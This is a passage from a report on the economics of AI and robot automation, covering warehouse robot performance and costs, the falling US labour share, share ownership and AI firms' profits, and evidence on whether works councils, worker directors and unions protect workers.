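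South Korea has the most robots relative to its workforce, but its manufacturers still employ about nine people for every robot. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) reports 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees there. Outside factories, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

By the spring of 2025, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless taxi rides a week in a handful of American cities. Driverless trucks were further behind. Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. Warehouse work is harder than driving in one respect, because a robot that fills shelves has to push against objects all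 day, while a vehicle only has to avoid them.

### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. Most of the robots are mobile machines that carry shelves to people. Amazon plans to more than double its number of robotic arms this year.

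Amazon's longer-term targets are much more ambitious. Fortune (2025) described internal documents, obtained by The New York Times, that showed Amazon aimed to automate 75% of its operations and avoid hiring more than 160,000 Americans by 2027. That would save about 30 cents on each item it delivers. The Times article, quoted in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, says avoided hires could exceed 600,000 by 2033, while sales double. Amazon could do this without dismissing anyone, but 600,000 people would have to find work elsewhere.

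The evidence from Amazon's hiring so far is mixed. Average staffing per site has fallen to 670, the lowest in 16 years, according to The Independent's *Amazon expects to have as many robots as human staff by 2027*. But an Amazon robotics leader told Fortune (2025) that even a highly automated warehouse could employ a thousand people or more. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires* that Amazon intended to hire over 300,000 seasonal workers this autumn, 20% more than last year. This doesn't refute the plan, because seasonal hiring can grow while permanent hiring shrinks.

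The most detailed evidence comes from Amazon's robots that pack items onto crowded fabric shelves. By March 2025 they averaged 224 items an hour in a working warehouse, compared with 243 for people on the same floor, according to *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025). Earlier robots were much slower at a related task. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the best robot in the 2015 contest handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could do about 400 an hour. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the next year's winner reached about 100.

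One person feeds three of these robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, so the labour per item falls by 64%. But 4.8% of attempts end in a mistake, usually a dropped item, which comes to about 38 an hour for the three robots. If a person takes a minute to fix each one, the labour saving falls to 41%.

People stow items this way more than 14 billion times a year. If robots took over the 80% of items that Amazon wants them to handle, they would replace about 23,000 full-time jobs and create about 8,000 jobs feeding items to the robots. The net loss of 15,000 jobs would be 1% of Amazon's workforce. To avoid 600,000 hires, Amazon would have to automate many other tasks.

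### Pilots and humanoids

Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, in October 2025. The company had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon said it would reuse the technology, but this is a good reason not to count announcements as deployments.

Success rates from trials can also mislead. In one trial, Amazon's Vulcan robot succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to take an item off a shelf. But it completed only 71.5% of the requests it received because it never attempted some of them, according to the technology site btw.media.

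Humanoid robots are mostly at an earlier stage. Jacobin reports that Japan Airlines is introducing them at Tokyo's Haneda airport to load and unload cargo, and hopes they will later take on other tasks. Osaka Metro began testing a humanoid guide in August, according to News On Japan's *Osaka Metro Trials Humanoid Robot*. The guide answers passengers' questions, which a screen could also do.

Humanoid robots are appealing because they could use places and tools designed for people. But an employer with one large, repetitive job may do better with a specialised machine. At Tokyo's Narita airport, Japan Airlines has introduced a robotic system just for washing aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Japan Airlines Rolls Out Aircraft-Washing Robot*.

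### What a robot costs per hour

*Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) estimates that a robot arm for precise assembly costs $60,000 and lasts 20,000 hours, which comes to $3 an hour. The arm works at a quarter of a person's speed, so it costs $12 to do what a person does in an hour. This is well below assembly workers' wages in all the rich countries the paper examines, and near break-even in China and Mexico.

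Their $12 leaves out upkeep and supervision. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of mobile robots, cites yearly maintenance costs of 10–20% of the purchase price and a wage of about $24 an hour for someone who manages a fleet. The full calculation is:

Cost of one human hour's work = (price ÷ lifetime hours + yearly upkeep ÷ yearly hours + supervisor's wage ÷ robots per supervisor) ÷ speed relative to a person

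Suppose the arm runs 8,000 hours a year, upkeep costs 15% of the price and one person supervises ten robots. An hour of the robot's time then costs $6.53, made up of $3.00 for the purchase, $1.13 for upkeep and $2.40 for supervision. The equivalent of one human hour costs $26. The median American wage is about $24 an hour before benefits, so with upkeep and supervision included, the robot is no longer clearly cheaper than a worker.

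The table shows how this $26 changes when one input becomes twice as good or half as good.

| Input | Starting value | Twice as good | Half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 25% of a person's | $13 | $52 |
| Price | $60,000 | $18 | $43 |
| Lifetime | 20,000 hours | $20 | $38 |
| Supervision | Ten robots per person | $21 | $36 |
| Upkeep | 15% of price a year | $24 | $31 |

Speed matters most, because every other cost is divided by it. A robot as fast as a person would cost under $7. But the amount of supervision can vary far more than twofold. If every robot needed its own supervisor, the cost would exceed $110. A pilot with an engineer standing beside the machine has roughly that ratio of supervisors to robots.

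Robots also need services such as installation, programming and maintenance, which make up about two-thirds of their total cost, according to an estimate that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite. If the $60,000 covers only the other third, the cost rises from $26 to about $46.

Failures raise the cost further. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring the cost per successful task, including the cost of failed attempts and human help. Amazon's shelf-packing robots damaged something in 0.24% of attempts. If each accident cost $20, that would add about 5 cents per item, half the cost of paying a person $24 an hour to stow it. People damage things too, so a comparison should include only the difference in damage costs.

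### What still holds robots back

Precise handling is hard for robots because cameras can't measure friction or the force on a part when it jams. Voigt and Haddadin tested robots on 22 tasks, such as inserting plugs and keys. Robots that learned by trial and error, with little built-in knowledge of physics, succeeded 5.7% of the time on average. Giving them more of this knowledge raised the rate to at most 46%. A system with a detailed model of the forces and stages involved reached 100% on all 22 tasks after less than an hour of learning on each.

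The same system completed four real assembly jobs from industry at least 50 times each, and a step failed only once. Robots can therefore do some of the skilled handwork that factories still give to people. But engineers had to describe the structure of each kind of task in advance and tell the robot where each part should go.

Robots designed for a wider range of tasks are less dependable. Voigt and Haddadin found published success rates above 99% only for narrow, repeated tasks such as folding laundry. The rate they found for household tasks in unfamiliar homes was 56%. In *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026), a humanoid trained on 200 human demonstrations per task scored 62% at closing a drawer and 38% at opening a fridge.

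Small error rates add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 23-step assembly without a mistake only 63% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 98% of the time. This is why a robot that does well in a demonstration can still be years away from working unattended in a factory overnight.

Robots that work near people also have to meet safety standards. The Robot Report, summarising the International Federation of Robotics, notes that AI makes testing and validation much more complex, because engineers can't list in advance everything the robot might do.

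Even if robots were perfect, manufacturers would need time to build enough of them. Raising the whole world to South Korea's robot density would take about 30 million more industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, and at that rate adding 30 million would take about 37 years, even if no robots wore out. Production could grow much faster if demand soared, especially with robots helping to build robots, but a few years of rapid growth would still leave most physical work to people.

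### Ageing countries

A robot that fills a vacant job does not displace a worker. The Japanese railway company JR West has unveiled maintenance robots, including a humanoid, to cope with labour shortages and reduce accidents, according to News On Japan's *JR West Unveils Humanoid Robots*. China's robot industry also expects an ageing population to keep demand growing, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute Europe's early lead over the United States in robots largely to its faster ageing.

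Ageing doesn't guarantee more robots, though. Japan installed 19% fewer industrial robots in 2025 than the year before.

Filling vacancies with robots can still hurt workers. An airport that can't find enough baggage handlers has to offer higher pay, and robots reduce that pressure. If a recession later ends the shortage, an employer might keep the robots, which it has already paid for, and dismiss people.

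### What would show automation at scale

The number of robots is a poor measure of how much physical work they have taken over, because a machine that carries shelves and one that replaces a driver both count as one. Hours of human work per parcel, per car or per mile would be a much better measure, provided they include the hours of contractors, remote operators and the people who fix mistakes. Output per employee can also mislead. The Independent reports that Amazon now ships nearly 3,870 packages a year per employee, up from 175 in 2015, but over those years Amazon also took over many deliveries it used to give to other carriers.

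Repeat orders for humanoids and other new robots would be more convincing than pilot projects, since a customer who buys a thousand more machines after using ten for a year has presumably found them profitable. Companies could also publish how many hours their robots work between human interventions.

Employment and pay in physical occupations would show whether they can still absorb displaced office workers. If office workers are crowding into these occupations, employment there will grow while pay lags. If robots are taking over the work, employers will need fewer people even as they deliver more parcels and build more cars.

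## Whether income is moving from workers to owners

Premise 4, that workers' income will pass to the owners of the machines, could come true long before machines displace many people. In the United States, workers' share of income is already the lowest on record, but most of the decline happened before ChatGPT was released.

Autor and Kausik report that labour's share of American income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They credit the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the figures can't come from the Bureau's main quarterly series, which covers businesses outside farming. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that series peaking at 66.2% in 1960 and staying mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. It fell to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and to a new low of 52.8% in the second, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its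 lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Because the figures come from different series, comparing 58.4% in 2019 with 52.8% in 2026 would exaggerate the recent fall.

A simpler measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. That share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 that employees get less than half.

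Labour's share of income has risen slightly in some other rich countries. In Autor and Kausik's data for Japan and ten European countries, the average share rose by 0.06% a year between 1995 and 2021, enough to take it from 60% to about 61%. The data end too early to show any effect of today's AI, but they are some evidence against the idea that modern technology inevitably lowers labour's share.

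### What counts as pay

A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools. Statisticians can't observe the split, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

Suppose an economy has an income of 100. Employees work 80 hours and get 50, the self-employed work 20 hours and get 20, and companies keep 30. The labour share is 50% if only employees' pay counts. The Bureau's method treats 12.5 of the self-employed income as pay, which makes the share 62.5%. Counting all 20 as pay would make the share 70%.

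How labour's share is measured also affects its trend. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin estimated in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that about a third of the fall over the previous 25 years was an artefact, because the published figures increasingly understated what self-employed people earned by working. Incorporated businesses create a similar problem because their owners can take income as salary or as profit, and American tax changes in 1986 gave many of them a reason to prefer profit. When a dentist who owns her practice switches from salary to profit, labour's share falls although she does the same work for the same money.

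Depreciation, the value that machines lose as they wear out or become obsolete, matters more for AI. The usual measures of the labour share ignore it. In this invented example, an economy starts using chips that soon go out of date:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Pay | 60 | 60 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 |
| Owners' income after depreciation | 30 | 30 |
| Labour share of output | 60% | 55% |
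| Labour share after depreciation | 67% | 67% |

Suppose the economy produces 10 more but needs all of it to replace old chips. The usual labour share falls by more than five points, even though owners are no richer and workers no poorer. AI chips lose value much faster than buildings do, so some of the fall during an AI boom could come from replacing chips rather than from income moving to owners.

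### Explanations of the long decline

Economists still disagree about how much of the decline in workers' share of economic output comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or the way businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). The other main proposed causes are globalisation, market power and housing.

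The best evidence that automation lowered labour's share of income comes from comparing industries. Autor and Salomons found that labour's share fell further where productivity grew faster, and in metalworking it fell further where computerised tools spread more. When firms just buy more machines because they have become cheaper, labour's share falls only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Autor and Kausik put it below 1 in the United States and at an imprecise 0.72 in the other countries. If automation caused the decline, it probably did so by taking over workers' tasks and not just by adding machines.

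Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) supports market power as the explanation instead. Barkai estimated what American companies needed to pay investors to finance their buildings, machines and software. If workers had lost income because machines replaced them, this cost should have grown as a share of output. But its share shrank, and the share going to profits beyond it grew. A company with few competitors can make such profits by charging more than its costs. The result depends on how well economists can measure software, brands and the return investors require, so it is suggestive at best.

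An earlier paper by Autor and other colleagues, *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), found that labour's share fell most in industries where sales became concentrated in a few firms. Much of the decline came from the growth of firms that already spent little of their revenue on labour, while the typical firm's labour share changed less. Market power could explain this, but so could automation if the biggest firms got big by automating first.

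Wossnig cites Matthew Rognlie's 2015 finding that housing and markups (the gap between prices and costs) account for much of the measured rise in capital's share, and productive capital for less. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords renting to themselves, so rising rents increase capital income even when no machine has replaced a worker. This is a good reason to distrust figures for the whole economy, including the 49.6%. But housing can't explain much of the fall in the Bureau's quarterly series, which leaves out owner-occupied homes.

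Elsby and colleagues thought the most likely cause was globalisation, because labour's share fell most in industries that faced more competition from imports. A manufacturer that moves its assembly line to China but keeps its patents and designers at home pays less to American workers for each dollar of profit.

The left-wing explanation is weaker unions. Jacobin's *Profits Are Soaring. Workers’ Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026) attributes the record low in labour's share to decades of lost worker power. American union membership has fallen sharply, but Elsby and colleagues found only inconclusive evidence that this lowered labour's share. Unions can also matter indirectly, because a firm with few competitors can keep more of its profit if no union bargains for some of it.

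Labour's share did not fall on average in the other eleven countries, although they could buy the same machines and the same Chinese goods. By this rough test, technology and trade alone are poor explanations of the American decline. Something about American companies or labour law probably determined who got the gains.

### Why the share fell again in 2026

The labour share can be written as a simple ratio:

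Labour share = labour cost per unit of output ÷ price per unit of output

If a loaf takes £1 of labour and sells for £2, labour's share of the price is 50%. If the baker raises the price to £2.20, that share falls to about 45% without any automation.

Something similar happened in the second quarter of 2026. By the Bureau's first estimates, labour costs per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.3%, while the prices of what businesses produced rose at 7.0%. If prices had risen at 2% instead, with the same labour costs, labour's share would have been about 53.6%, almost unchanged from the first quarter. Productivity grew at only 1.4%. The latest drop therefore looks much more like an effect of inflation than of automation.

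The inflation came largely from oil, according to Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. AI may have contributed a little, since demand for chips has pushed up computer prices. Those prices had been falling, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to Baker (2026), *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*.

The third quarter fits an AI explanation better. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour costs per unit fell at a rate of 0.7%. If business prices rose at all, labour's share fell again, this time while output per hour was growing fast. But one quarter proves little, since productivity grew even faster in the third quarter of 2025 and then slowed.

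Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind record profit margins mostly predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) suggests that early effects of AI may be part of the explanation. The longer record favours Daco's view, since output per hour grew by 2.1% a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, the same as its average since 1947.

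Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. In 2025, hourly pay and benefits outside farming rose 1.6% after inflation. But in the year to the second quarter of 2026, they fell 0.1% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.2%. Over that year, at least, workers did not get the higher wages that Autor and Kausik expect from a falling labour share.

### Who owns the shares

Whether a shift from pay to profit makes society more unequal depends on who receives the profit. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts for 2025 show that the wealthiest 1% of American households own about half of the company shares and mutual funds that households hold. The next 9% own about 37%, the next 40% about 12%, and the poorer half about 1%.

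If 1% of American output, roughly $330 billion a year, moved from pay to dividends and followed this pattern, households in the poorer half would get an average of about $50 a year, while those in the top 1% would get more than $120,000.

These figures leave out workplace pension funds, which spread ownership further. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of families owned shares, usually through a retirement account, though only 21% owned any directly. The median holding among the 58% was $52,000. If AI raised the value of that holding by half, the family would gain $26,000, about six months of the median wage. That would help, but it would not make up for a lost career, and the 42% of families without shares would get nothing.

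Some pension savers also gain nothing when share prices rise. A retired teacher whose pension is based on her final salary gets the same payment whatever the fund's shares are worth. Her employer gains instead, because it can pay less into the fund.

Premise 5 is accurate that ownership in the United States is narrow now, but its claim that ownership will stay narrow is a prediction. Ownership matters in Bayraktar's model because a low-skilled household with enough shares receives some of the income that workers lose, which partly insulates it from automation.

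### Where the money spent on AI goes

American corporate profits were $4.42 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter, or 13.37% of GDP, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). They grew 23% in a year, while the economy grew 6% before adjusting for inflation. If profits had grown only as fast as the economy, they would have been about $610 billion lower.

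AI developers did not receive this money. In its securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

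Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter, so it may well become profitable again. But rapid revenue growth doesn't guarantee profit when a developer has to keep buying computing power while chips are scarce and rivals sell similar models.

Much of the developers' spending goes to cloud companies, which rent out data centres, and through them to chip makers. Nvidia made a net profit of $31.9 billion in the quarter to October 2025, or 56% of its $57 billion revenue. Few companies can design chips as good as Nvidia's, and fewer still can manufacture them. In the payroll example, a software company with no competitors could charge almost everything its customer saved in wages. So far chip makers have come closer to that position than AI developers have.

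Some of the income leaves the United States. Roytburg reports that American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Part of that money goes to workers and shareholders in the countries that make the chips and assemble the servers.

Accounting rules also make profits rise early in an investment boom. Suppose a cloud company pays $60 billion for chips that cost $25 billion to make. The chip maker records a $35 billion profit immediately, while the cloud company spreads its cost over six years, at $10 billion a year. In the first year, their combined profit rises by $25 billion even if the chips earn nothing. If the chips never earn anything, the two companies lose a combined $25 billion over the six years. High profits in 2026 therefore don't prove that AI is already saving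 its users money.

Customers gain when AI gets cheaper. Wossnig cites an estimate that the price per token, the small piece of text developers usually charge for, has fallen by a factor of roughly 200 a year. Businesses that use AI keep the benefit until competition makes them cut their own prices. No one has good figures for how much customers or businesses have gained, and free or cheap chatbot help barely appears in national income.

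AI developers still earn far less than the incomes that worry economists. In his simulations, Wossnig assumes that the owners of AI collect about an eighth of an economy's output in licence fees, and he regards this as conservative. In the United States, that would be more than $4 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at the latest rate, or 0.2% of American output, even though it has customers worldwide.

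### Fortunes and income

AI has already made some people very rich. Forbes estimated the fortune of Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, at $21 billion in 2023 and $99 billion in 2025. Nvidia paid shareholders only 4 cents a share in 2025, so his stake of about 3.5% earned him roughly $35 million in dividends. The rest of his gain came from a higher share price.

Share prices rise when investors expect more profit. If a company earns $1 billion a year and investors value it at $20 billion, a founder with a tenth of the shares has a stake worth $2 billion. If investors come to expect four times the profit, her stake is worth $8 billion before the company's profit rises or any worker loses income. She can sell some shares, but the cash comes from the buyers, who lose money if the profits never arrive.

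National income excludes gains in the value of shares, so the fall in labour's share and the rise in AI fortunes are separate facts. Company accounts, however, can count changes in the value of shares as profit or loss. Amazon's pre-tax profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion from the higher value of its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's net loss a year later was $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. Such a charge usually grows when the shares become more valuable, so a company can report a large loss because its investors' holdings have gained value.

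Baker thinks stock market gains drove the growth in consumer spending in the third quarter. Some AI wealth counts as labour income, because statisticians generally treat shares that an engineer receives from her employer as pay. A few thousand very rich employees could therefore hold up the labour share while most people's wages stagnated.

### What would settle it

A fall in the labour share isn't enough to show that AI is the cause, since oil prices, depreciation and market power can all lower it. If AI is responsible, output per hour should keep growing well above 2.1% a year while pay lags behind. The fall should be largest in industries that use AI heavily, such as insurance and software, and should still appear after subtracting depreciation. It should also reach countries such as Germany and Japan, where labour's share had held up.

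Profits in those industries are the main data to watch. If insurers' wage bills shrink and their margins stay high for several years, income is moving from their workers to their owners. If margins rise briefly and premiums then fall, customers are getting the gains. AI developers' operating profits would show whether the gains are going to them instead, and dividends and share buybacks would show how much cash shareholders have received.

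The AI explanation would look much weaker if oil prices fell and the Bureau's quarterly series returned to 54–57% while businesses kept adopting AI. It would also look weaker if profits dropped as soon as companies stopped building data centres, because that would mean the investment boom had produced those profits.

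## Whether workers with a say over automation fare better

Other rich countries have bought much the same machines as the United States without a similar fall in labour's share of income, so laws and bargaining may influence who gains from automation. Supporters of worker control claim, more narrowly, that fewer people lose jobs or pay where workers can influence how their employer automates. The best evidence, from Germany, supports a modest version of this claim for people who already have a job but is less encouraging for people looking for one.

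A union can bargain over technology, backed by the threat of a strike, and get limits on it written into a contract. Employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone at one site and has legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes a veto. They can also elect some of the company's directors. In a co-operative, they own the firm and can decide everything, though workers in the Italian co-operatives described earlier seem to have protected their jobs by accepting lower pay.

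### Robots and German works councils

Workers at any German site with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, and about 40% of German workers have one. Management must consult the council about new technology but can usually go ahead without its consent. The council has more power over dismissals, which it can block unless a labour court overrules it.

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied 17,721 production workers at 718 plants, some of which got their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker at a plant that got robots with a similar worker at a plant that didn't, in the same industry and with the same works council status. The difference between the two workers' later careers is an estimate of the robots' effect. They then compared this difference between plants with and without councils.

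Three years after robots arrived, workers at plants with a council were about 4 percentage points more likely to still work at the same plant than matched workers at plants without robots. At plants without a council, robots brought no such gain, and workers' chance of having any job fell by about 1 point overall and about 3 points for those aged 55 and over. Most younger workers who left found other work.

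Councils made no difference to average pay, but people in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more than they would have without one. The gap arose because their counterparts in workplaces without councils took pay cuts. A council can't bargain over wages directly, but it can resist moving someone to a lower pay grade. Some of this protection may have come at the expense of other staff, since Findeisen and colleagues also found that councils limited the earnings gains of people outside production.

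The councils kept more people in their jobs only where employers could easily have found replacements. Where workers were scarce, employers had their own reasons to keep people. Mass displacement would make workers plentiful almost everywhere, so councils might matter more if they could withstand much greater pressure to cut jobs.

Plants with councils were no less likely to get robots than plants without them, and had about as many per worker. More of their robots were the large, fenced-off kind, which usually produces more. While the robots were arriving, the share of staff in training was 15 percentage points higher than at comparable plants without councils, up from a gap of 5 points before.

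A council may lead a firm to choose better machines by making dismissals costly. If the firm has to spend £5,000 retraining each clerk it replaces, a machine that saves £1,000 a year isn't worth buying, but one that saves £15,000 a year still is. The productivity figures fit this explanation. After the robots arrived, plants with councils produced about 30% more value per worker than comparable plants without councils, up from 12% before. But the figures come from roughly 200 plants and are imprecise enough that chance could explain why the gap widened.

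Employees choose whether to elect a council, so plants with one may differ in ways the matching did not account for, such as having better managers. The study is still the most direct test of worker control during automation, although it covers ordinary factory robots, not AI.

### Seats on the board

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff want workers at large corporations to elect at least 45% of the directors, "similar to what happens in Germany". In German firms with between 500 and 2,000 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. In larger firms they elect half, but the shareholders' side can break a tie.

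A change in German law made it possible to measure the effect of worker directors. Until 1994, nearly all stock corporations had to give workers a third of board seats, however small the company was. Parliament dropped the rule for small companies incorporated from 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones, so similar companies founded a few months apart had permanently different boards. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared them and found no measurable effect of worker directors on wages. They could rule out an effect of more than about 4% on a firm's pay level. Labour's share of income didn't rise either.

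Companies with worker directors didn't invest less. If anything, they had more capital, although some economists had predicted that workers would use their board seats to raise their own pay at the expense of new equipment.

Labour relations are more hostile in France, where a 2015 law required firms with at least 1,000 employees to have one or two employee directors. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, found that fewer people left these firms and that the firms used fewer fixed-term contracts, but wages mostly didn't change. Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux (2025), in *Labor empowerment in corporate boards*, found that French employee directors have little access to board committees and doubt they can influence much.

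Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, similarly explain the small effects across Europe by noting that shareholders can almost always outvote workers. They could under the Senate proposal too, since on a board of 20, workers would elect nine directors and shareholders eleven. The European evidence suggests that such a board wouldn't deter investors, but also couldn't stop shareholders determined to automate. None of these studies looked at automation separately, so worker directors could still help in ways that average wages don't reveal, for example by hearing about a plan early enough to change it.

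### Dockers, writers and actors

Unions with a credible strike threat have won stronger terms. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, broke off contract talks over an automatic gate in Mobile, Alabama. It said the gate processed trucks without union labour, in breach of the existing contract. About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike that October, demanding large pay rises and a ban on full or partial automation.

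The dockers went back to work after three days with a promised pay rise of 62% over six years. The contract they approved in February 2025 keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment until 2030. It allows partly automated machines under conditions, and employers reportedly promised new jobs alongside new cranes. The dockers got less than they demanded but far more than a right to be consulted. To enforce the contract, they also have to notice breaches and be able to stop work over them, as the gate in Mobile showed.

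Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118. Under the writers' contract, text generated by AI isn't written material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The contract doesn't ban AI, but studios can't make a writer use it and must disclose any AI-generated text they give a writer. The actors' contract requires consent and payment for digital copies of a performer. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a person must notify the union and bargain over it.

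These terms do more to protect credit and pay than to protect the number of jobs, because a studio can order fewer series without breaking any rule. They are also hard to enforce, since a writer may never learn that an executive's notes came from a chatbot. The writers' contract left open whether studios could train AI on scripts, and in December 2024 the guild was still urging studios to sue AI companies over such training. Both contracts expired in mid-2026, so the unions had to negotiate again after only three years, when AI was far more capable.

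### Hyundai's humanoids

Hyundai's South Korean workers have gone on strike over robots that haven't yet reached their assembly lines. The carmaker owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. In January 2026 the union said "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). The union later demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions under AI, and a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

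Overtime pay was at stake as well as jobs. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing a switch from hourly pay to a monthly salary, which could protect workers' income if robots reduced their hours.

The union began partial strikes in July, and in August it held its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. The strikes could do this much damage because Hyundai still needs these workers to build cars.

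They used that power mostly to win money. Members got 100,000 won (about $73) more a month, large bonuses and some shares. On robots, Hyundai agreed to share information about new technology and to work with employees on changes in the industry (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, 2026). It also agreed to hire 500 production workers. The reported terms include neither a job guarantee nor a union veto over robots. In the vote, 38% rejected the deal (Choi, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*, 2026).

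The union can count the new hires, who are due to start from the second half of 2027. The promise to share information will be harder to enforce, because workers can't easily tell what management has left out.

### The Lucas plan

The dockers, actors and Hyundai workers were responding to technology that others had chosen, but in 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, tried to choose it themselves. The company was cutting jobs, and the stewards asked workers at each site what else they could make with their skills and equipment. Their plan listed about 150 products, including heat pumps, kidney machines and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. It also proposed remote-controlled tools that would follow a skilled worker's movements and so still need the worker. Noble described a similar choice in machine tools.

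Management rejected the plan, the Labour government gave it little practical support, and the job cuts continued. Heat pumps have since become a large industry, so some of the ideas were commercially sound, though Lucas might not have been able to make money from them in the 1970s. The workers had no power to make the company invest in any of the products, and a German works council wouldn't have had that power either.

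### A shorter week instead of fewer workers

Sanders's staff also propose a 32-hour week with no loss in pay. Someone who now works 40 hours would earn 25% more per hour, so output per hour would have to rise by 25% to keep the cost of each unit the same.

AI might raise productivity enough to shorten the working week without reducing output. Suppose it makes five clerks 25% more productive, and their clients don't want any more work done. The employer can keep all five at full pay for 32 hours a week, or keep four for 40 hours and dismiss the fifth. Both options produce the same output, but the dismissal saves a salary. Employers who are free to choose will usually prefer the dismissal, so workers need a law or a strong union to get the shorter week.

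Trials of shorter hours have gone well for the people in them. In Britain in 2022, 61 organisations with about 2,900 employees cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Staff reported less burnout, and 56 of the organisations decided to continue. But the employers had volunteered and presumably expected it to work, and average hours fell only from 38 to 34 a week. The trial also can't show whether shorter hours save jobs during automation, because the employers weren't replacing their staff.

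France had a worse result when it cut the standard week by law from 40 hours to 39 in 1982. Most workers kept their monthly pay. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had been working 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs than people who already worked slightly less. The law raised the cost of an hour's work without making the hour more productive. Shortening the week is safer after AI has raised productivity than before.

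### Insiders, outsiders and rivals

Workers with a say may protect themselves at the expense of people who don't yet have a job. Findeisen and colleagues found that automating plants with councils employed about as many people as those without, but hired fewer newcomers. For example, a plant that needs 100 workers and loses 12 hires 12 replacements. If a council persuades managers to keep four of the 12, the plant hires only eight.

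This may still be a good trade, because an older worker who loses a job may never find another, while young Germans displaced by robots mostly found other work. It looks worse if young people are struggling to find work everywhere, as they may be in American occupations exposed to AI. German factories that bought robots had already spared their existing workers mainly by hiring fewer young people, though *German Robots*, by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, also finds that the workers who stayed earned less.

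But unions seem to do more than shift losses from members to outsiders. Later work by Dauth and colleagues found that robots' negative effects on employment were concentrated in German regions with few union members. If strong unions merely kept newcomers out, robots should have reduced total employment in their regions too. Unions can also bargain for newcomers, as Hyundai's union did on a small scale.

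Another objection is that a firm whose workers resist automation will relocate or lose business to its rivals. If the payroll bureau's staff vetoed the AI system, rivals that used one could undercut the bureau by £90,000. An industry-wide agreement removes this problem among the firms that sign it, but foreign or non-union competitors could still undercut them.

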